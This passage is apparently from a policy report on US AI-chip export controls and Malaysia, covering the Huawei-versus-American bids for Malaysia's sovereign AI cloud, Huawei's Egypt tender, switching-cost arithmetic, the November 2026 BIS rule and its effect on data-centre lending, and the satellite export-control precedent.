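The warning strongly deters private operators even if Washington never enforces it. Suppose an operator could save $20 million by choosing Huawei, but sees a 5% chance that Washington would cut off its Nvidia chips in response, at a cost of $600 million. The expected loss of $30 million exceeds the saving, so the operator turns Huawei down. A government that wants one small system for its own files has less Nvidia business to lose, but it has other interests at stake. In October 2025, Malaysia agreed to cooperate with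 Washington on export controls and sanctions as part of a set of trade agreements, according to Oman Observer's *Trump opens Asia trip with trade deals*.

### The RM2 billion project

Malaysia set aside RM2 billion (about $490 million) in its 2026 budget for a "sovereign" AI cloud, meant to keep government data in the country and under Malaysian control. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* reports that Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages it. On September 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the government was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C, a chip Washington had named in its warning. Choosing it would have made Malaysia the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

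The government had signed nothing, and Bloomberg's sources did not know how many chips it would buy. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that one of them said officials regarded the decision as purely commercial. Price may have been one attraction, as Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) reports that Huawei was offering steep discounts during a worldwide memory shortage.

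This episode poses a problem for the lock-in argument. By September 2026, Malaysian data centres had been filling up with Nvidia chips for several years, yet the government, which owned little of that hardware or the code running on it, still considered Huawei for its own purchase.

In late October, Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, telephoned Anwar to ask for American companies to have a part in the project. Rubio argued that Malaysia had started its 5G networks with the Swedish company Ericsson and later made room for Huawei, so it could do the same for American companies here. 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, says Malaysian officials were unhappy about the request but prepared to go along with it because the United States offered $50 million.

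Anwar was negotiating with Beijing too. On November 16, The Star's *Malaysia, China agree to AI, tech transfer cooperation, says PM Anwar* (2026) reported that China had agreed to share AI technology and train more Malaysians. Two days later, Trump and Anwar announced that a group of American companies would build a sovereign cloud for Malaysia's government. Malaysia's communications regulator said the United States intended to provide $50 million in financing, along with technical help and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* (Stan, 2026) notes that several of the technology deals from Trump's trip were intentions or offers, and that the White House did not name the companies in the Malaysian deal.

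By December 9 Malaysia was preparing to set up two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). IBM would lead the American group, which would include Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and US chip restrictions would not hold up its work. These are still plans, and it is not yet certain whether Malaysia will buy Huawei's Ascend chips or how many it would need.

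Sacks's warning was partly right, since Malaysia did look to Huawei, and without Rubio's call the Chinese system might have been the only one. But Malaysia could buy American chips throughout this period, so a shortage of licences does not explain its interest in Huawei. The government wanted control over its data and a good price, and more Nvidia sales to landlords in Johor would not have provided either. The $50 million is about a tenth of the project's budget, which suggests that Washington can win a share of such projects fairly cheaply if it bids.

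### Huawei's bid in Egypt

Huawei also competed for a government order in Egypt. In late August 2026 a tender document showed that it had offered to build AI data centres there within 12 months. According to Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, the offer included 1,408 Ascend 950 chips for training models and another 600 chips, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. The centres would serve the military, surveillance and other parts of government, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

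Pixel Magazine estimates that all 2,008 chips together have only as much computing power as a few hundred of Nvidia's best GPUs. Even so, the State Department began putting together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on September 1, and the two governments agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI. In *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, Lee (2026) credits the American side with the larger success. However, a signed contract for the data centres would be much better evidence of who won the tender.

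Pixel Magazine says the bid could lead to the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres outside China, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Those failures suggest that Huawei had trouble finding willing buyers as well as making chips. But they came before its supply improved, so they may be a poor guide to how it will do in 2027.

### What a small sale is worth

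A hundred deals the size of the Egyptian bid would take about 200,000 Ascend chips, a fifth of Huawei's 2026 output in McGuire's moderate case. If five Ascends match one of Nvidia's best chips, those 200,000 would provide as much computing power as 40,000 Nvidia chips, or 0.6% of the number McGuire expected Nvidia to make that year. Huawei therefore can't take much of the world market through deals like these.

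Huawei could still gain a lot from its first few sales. With a working data centre in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur, it would have a customer to show other buyers, and its engineers would learn which faults appear outside China. Local companies could learn to maintain the system and then offer the same service to other ministries. Anwar's government is already encouraging Malaysian telecoms companies to develop AI systems with foreign partners, according to Сизов.

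Beijing could also subsidise the sales cheaply. At an assumed price of $15,000 per chip, giving Egypt all 2,008 chips would cost about $30 million, less than Washington has offered to put into Malaysia's project. Beijing could pay for dozens of such gifts, but each would take chips from Chinese companies that are waiting for them.

Buyers also gain from the competition. A government that invites Huawei to bid may get a better offer from the Americans, even if it never intended to buy Chinese chips. Malaysia received an offer of $50 million and a call from the secretary of state. Other countries may have noticed, so some of the interest they show in Huawei from now on could be bargaining.

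Market share is a poor guide to why Washington cares about these deals. A few hundred chips that handle a country's military files could matter more to American officials than tens of thousands that ByteDance rents in Johor. Small government orders matter most to anyone worried about surveillance or access to secrets, and they are also the orders Huawei is best able to fill.

### Would Huawei's customers stay?

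Sacks's argument assumes that a country that starts with Huawei would find it hard to switch. But switching from Huawei to Nvidia may be easier than the reverse, because most AI code already runs on Nvidia's CUDA software.

Few programmers outside China have worked with Huawei's software, so customers who left Huawei would lose little in network effects. A customer that wanted to expand would also have to trust Huawei to deliver more chips while its production was short. If Huawei couldn't deliver them, the customer would have to buy from another supplier, even if it preferred Huawei.

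But Huawei is trying to sell to governments, which could become more dependent on a supplier than a data-centre landlord does. In the Malaysian project, the state pays for the system, owns the data and uses the results, and a state-linked company runs it. If Huawei also supplied the cloud software and maintenance staff, replacing the chips would mean rebuilding services that ministries used every day. The same would be true of the IBM group's system.

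Malaysia's 5G networks suggest that a first supplier can keep its business even when rivals enter the market. Malaysia brought in Huawei despite Ericsson's early start, even though telecoms equipment is harder to replace than AI chips. With two AI systems, the government would pay for some things twice, but its engineers would learn both, and it could move work between the systems if prices or politics changed.

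凤凰网 reports that officials are still working out how the two systems will operate together and which government data each will hold. How easily Malaysia could replace one supplier with the other depends on what they decide. If the same applications can run on both systems, Malaysia could drop either supplier at a modest cost. If one system alone holds the classified files and the other handles routine services, neither supplier could easily take over the other's part of the government.

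## How export rules change a buyer's choice

Running two AI systems would protect Malaysia if either supplier stopped selling, and American export rules are one reason a government might want that protection. Dependence on American chips gives American officials leverage, because the more a country depends on them, the more it loses when Washington withholds them. But when officials use that leverage, or threaten to, buyers learn their supply is less secure than they thought and have a reason to look elsewhere.

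### What an unreliable supplier costs

The condition for switching supplier was N × a + S > C, where the left side is the buyer's gain on the chips plus any subsidy, and C is the cost of switching. A risk of being cut off adds one more term:

N × a + S + p × L > C

- p is the chance that US rules will cut the buyer off before its next purchase, minus the chance that the rival will fail to deliver.
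- L is what losing the supply would cost the buyer.

The hypothetical buyer of 1,000 chips would save $3.5 million by switching but pay $20 million for porting, a net loss of $16.5 million. If a cut-off would cost it $60 million in lost business, switching becomes worthwhile once the probability of a cut-off, p, exceeds 27.5%. If AI agents reduced its porting cost to $6.14 million, that threshold would fall to 4.4%. Lower porting costs therefore make buyers more sensitive to American politics.

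The risk also changes which rivals are worth considering. AMD, Google and Amazon are the easiest alternatives to Nvidia, but the same US export rules cover their chips, so switching to them doesn't reduce p. Only a supplier outside American control would help. Huawei is one, but its chips are in short supply and the US has warned about using them.

How much a buyer would lose if its chip supply were cut off depends on how fast it is growing. An operator that has finished building would lose mainly repairs and updates, while one that has signed tenants but still needs chips to fill its data hall could lose most of its business.

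The buyer may find it cheaper to stay with Nvidia and prepare for a cut-off. Suppose the small buyer could halve its loss from a cut-off to $30 million by spending $3 million on portable code and a few rival chips. The spending would be worthwhile once the risk of a cut-off passed 10%, and the buyer would then leave Nvidia only if the risk passed 45%. Between 10% and 45%, Nvidia would keep all of the buyer's main orders, but Washington would have only half as much leverage over the buyer, a change that market-share figures would not show.

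### The worldwide cap that never applied

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited chip exports to most of the world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Buyers in the United States and 18 partners, none of them in Southeast Asia, could buy chips fairly freely. Even so, certain buyers in those places had to promise not to pass computing power on to other countries, including by renting it out, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

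Malaysia was in the middle group, where each country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Approved data-centre companies had separate allowances, and small orders did not count towards the cap. Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 chips into the region by November 2025, so the cap would have severely limited Malaysia's boom.

Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, told clients that the rule took effect on January 13 but that companies did not have to comply until May 15. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In the investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) argues that the rule had driven allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. The caps never stopped a shipment, so any government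 that negotiated elsewhere was reacting to the rule's announcement.

The May 2025 decision made chips easier to buy but did not settle the law. The rule's text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear which of the parts repeating older guidance were still valid. An operator planning a data centre in Johor knew the cap was gone but not what would replace it.

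### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. The new rule formally repeals most of the old one, including the national caps and the control on model weights, and adds two main licence requirements.

The first rule covers exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A seller needs a licence unless the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. If it is, the seller only has to report the transaction. Monthly reporting starts on December 1, according to Gayed. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

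The second requirement applies anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. Morrison Foerster lists several features that make this limit hard to avoid:

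- Data centres that are networked to work as one count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a tenant's chips between two linked buildings.
- The limit also applies when an operator gives existing chips to a Chinese tenant later, even if that operator had no part in the original export.
- A server built outside the United States is covered however small its American content.

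An exemption covers recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Stan adds that Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and could respond with import restrictions, further licence rules or blacklisting. Both Malaysia's government and its data centres therefore have something to lose.

The second requirement also reversed a long-standing position. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 note by the law firm Wiley. Operators that rented chips to Chinese companies could reasonably have relied on that advice. They could face penalties for business they had thought was legal if Washington acted on the contestable assertions in the new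 rule about past arrangements.

### How many chips is 12,000,000 TPP?

TPP uses speed in trillions of operations per second, and for a chip that handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The same sum gives much smaller numbers for newer chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

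| Nvidia chip | Speed × bit length | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 15,000 × 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips, so a data centre could give Chinese customers at most two full racks without a licence. ByteDance's reported plan for 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit. Smaller tenants can exceed the limit too. If the 300 servers that the four engineers from Beijing used in 2025 held eight H100s each, their total was more than three times the limit.

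The limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so ten customers with 100 H100s each would exceed it. The limit is fixed in TPP, so it will cover fewer chips with each generation unless BIS raises it.

### Deadlines, and who decides

Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, gives the deadline as February 17, 2027, and says shipments already on their way had until December 21 to arrive.

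The public can comment until January 19, only 29 days before the licence deadline, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule. Commerce issued it without the usual prior notice, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies, according to an American policy group cited in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

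Buyers also have to guess who will make the next decision. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that this had never happened before. The rule came out as President Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi Jinping. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, observed that Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings. A Malaysian company's supply may therefore depend partly on negotiations that don't include Malaysia.

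Ten months earlier, BIS had eased its policy on sales to China itself for chips below 21,000 TPP (BIS, 2026). More changes may follow, since American lawmakers want to add export controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*).

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the same Malaysian company faced a planned national cap, then no cap, and then a licence requirement that did not apply to its American competitors. These changes matter as much as the current rule to an investor who expects to use a server for five or six years.

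### The effects in Malaysia so far

Lenders reacted to the expectation of new restrictions before BIS released the rule. Three days before the release, bankers told Teoh that they had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. On November 17, the day after the release, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to the data-centre boom, fell by as much as 19.35%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

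Since then, banks have increasingly asked borrowers to show a US export licence before they draw money to buy chips. They also want to see who the customers are, because a borrower that loses its main Chinese tenant may be unable to repay. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes three loans in trouble:

| Borrower | Loan | Expected customer | What happened |
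|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion, partly for Malaysia | ByteDance, among others | Banks delayed sharing out the loan while seeking stricter terms |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba, in Malaysia | At least one bank declined to underwrite it |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent, in Thailand | A private credit fund stepped back |

Together they total about $7.3 billion, or 15% of the article's $48 billion figure for Southeast Asia's data-centre lending boom. All three borrowers were counting on Chinese customers. Samuel Tan, a Malaysian property consultant, similarly told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but is avoiding projects that depend heavily on such customers or have no clear way to comply.

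AIAIAI.FYI reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of this may overlap with the loans, and delayed projects may still go ahead. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that the server makers Dell and Super Micro told customers in the region they could not ship servers already on order. It also cites reports that some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

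Factors other than the US rule contributed to the slowdown. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data-centre investment in the first half of 2026, and Mustaffa gives RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing over the first nine months. If the two figures cover the same kinds of project, approvals fell from an average of RM48 billion a quarter to about RM28 billion in the third quarter, before the rule existed. A few large projects can change these totals a lot, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also reports that the industry was already facing questions about financing and returns.

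Malaysia's government has chosen to cooperate, and its investment agency told data centres not to host or serve Megaspeed and the other newly blacklisted companies. Enforcing the wider rule is harder. Johari, the trade minister, said that officials were struggling because they lacked proper records on chip customers, so Malaysia has asked Washington for the importers' names (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

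None of these reports describes a private Malaysian operator ordering Huawei chips instead. Operators have mostly waited, looked for other tenants or tried to sell. The switching condition predicts this when p has risen but the only supplier outside American control is short of chips. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if Huawei could deliver.

### An advantage for American cloud companies

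Microsoft can send Nvidia chips to its own data centre in Johor without the new country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one and wait. Suppose each wants to install 10,000 chips that would earn $2 an hour each after running costs. A three-month wait would cost the Malaysian company about $44 million in income, or 12.5% of what it paid for the chips at $35,000 each. It might earn some of that money later, but by then its customers could have signed with Microsoft. It will also find it harder to borrow if the bank wants to see a licence first.

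Gayed welcomes the exclusion and says it "explicitly favors" American companies in five fast-growing markets. According to Mustaffa, the United States was already Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved projects against about RM38 billion from China. But the exclusion removes only the country licence, so an American cloud company that wanted to serve one of Malaysia's Chinese tenants, such as ByteDance, above 12,000,000 TPP would face the same worldwide limit as any other company.

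If American companies own most of the new chips in Johor, they will probably replace them with American chips, either from Nvidia or designed in-house. Repeat orders would be close to certain, but Malaysian switching costs would have little to do with them. This could tie the region to American suppliers, though not in the way officials usually describe.

Malaysians would also depend on American companies in other ways. IFP argued that cloud services can be harder to leave than purchased chips, and a landlord that replaced a Chinese tenant with Google would depend on Google's rent. These ties also increase L, because a customer with no chips of its own could lose everything at once if Washington ordered the service to stop. A government that worries about this has good reason to keep its most important data on a system it owns, as Malaysia is trying to do.

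The exclusion also weakens the Malaysian cloud companies that the original lock-in argument relied on. If the licence requirement reduces them to renting data centre space to American cloud companies, they will have less code of their own and less say over which chips go into their buildings.

### What Malaysia promised in its trade agreement

Malaysia had already accepted some obligations on export controls, at least on paper. In the trade agreement that Trump and Anwar signed in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025, Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls and to ensure that Malaysian companies did not "backfill" them by selling what American companies were no longer allowed to sell. In return, the United States kept its new tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted a list of products.

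If these terms were fully in force, a change in US policy could create a new obligation for Malaysia without a new negotiation. But the agreement's standing is doubtful. It was to take effect only after both governments had notified each other that their domestic procedures were complete. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs of this kind, which removed much of what Malaysia was getting in return.

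The uncertainty makes little difference to a data centre, because the November rule binds anyone who sells or transfers the chips, whatever Malaysia has signed. The agreement did not exempt Malaysia from that rule either. Any promise that improves p would have to come from the United States, for instance a guaranteed time limit for licence decisions or a commitment not to cut off customers who had followed the rules.

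### The satellite precedent

American satellite makers went through something similar after 1999. In 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed soon after launch. American companies helped investigate, and members of Congress feared that their advice had also improved China's missiles. A law that took effect in March 1999 moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's list of weapons and military equipment. A foreign manufacturer then needed American permission to export a satellite that contained even one listed American part.

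American companies had an average of 83% of the commercial satellite market before 1999, but their share had since dropped to 50%, according to a 2006 article by Ryan Zelnio in The Space Review. European companies had made reliable supply a selling point. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, developed satellites that it advertised as free of parts covered by the American arms rules, and China launched one on its own rocket in 2007.

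People in the industry disagree about how much of the fall the rules caused. In a survey that BIS published in 2014, American space companies blamed export controls for $1 billion to $2 billion of lost sales from 2009 to 2012. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had reason to choose high figures. The telecoms crash also began within two years of the change in the law and cut orders for everyone. European manufacturers were improving anyway. The market is also small enough for chance to matter. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, each order is five percentage points of market share.

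Doing without American technology also proved harder than advertised. By 2013 Thales Alenia had stopped offering the satellites as free of controlled parts, and it blamed American suppliers for wrongly describing some components. In 2014 Washington moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on exporting them to China. By then American companies had worked under the stricter rules for more than 15 years.

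Satellite customers could change supplier more easily than data centres can. Each satellite is a separate order, an operator can run American and European ones side by side, and European models were about as good. A company in Johor that wants to avoid American rules would have to port its software and accept a much slower chip. Malaysian buyers are therefore likely to switch more slowly than satellite operators did, if they switch at all. But American satellite makers also started with more than 80% of their market, and customers still left once another supplier could do the job without an American licence.
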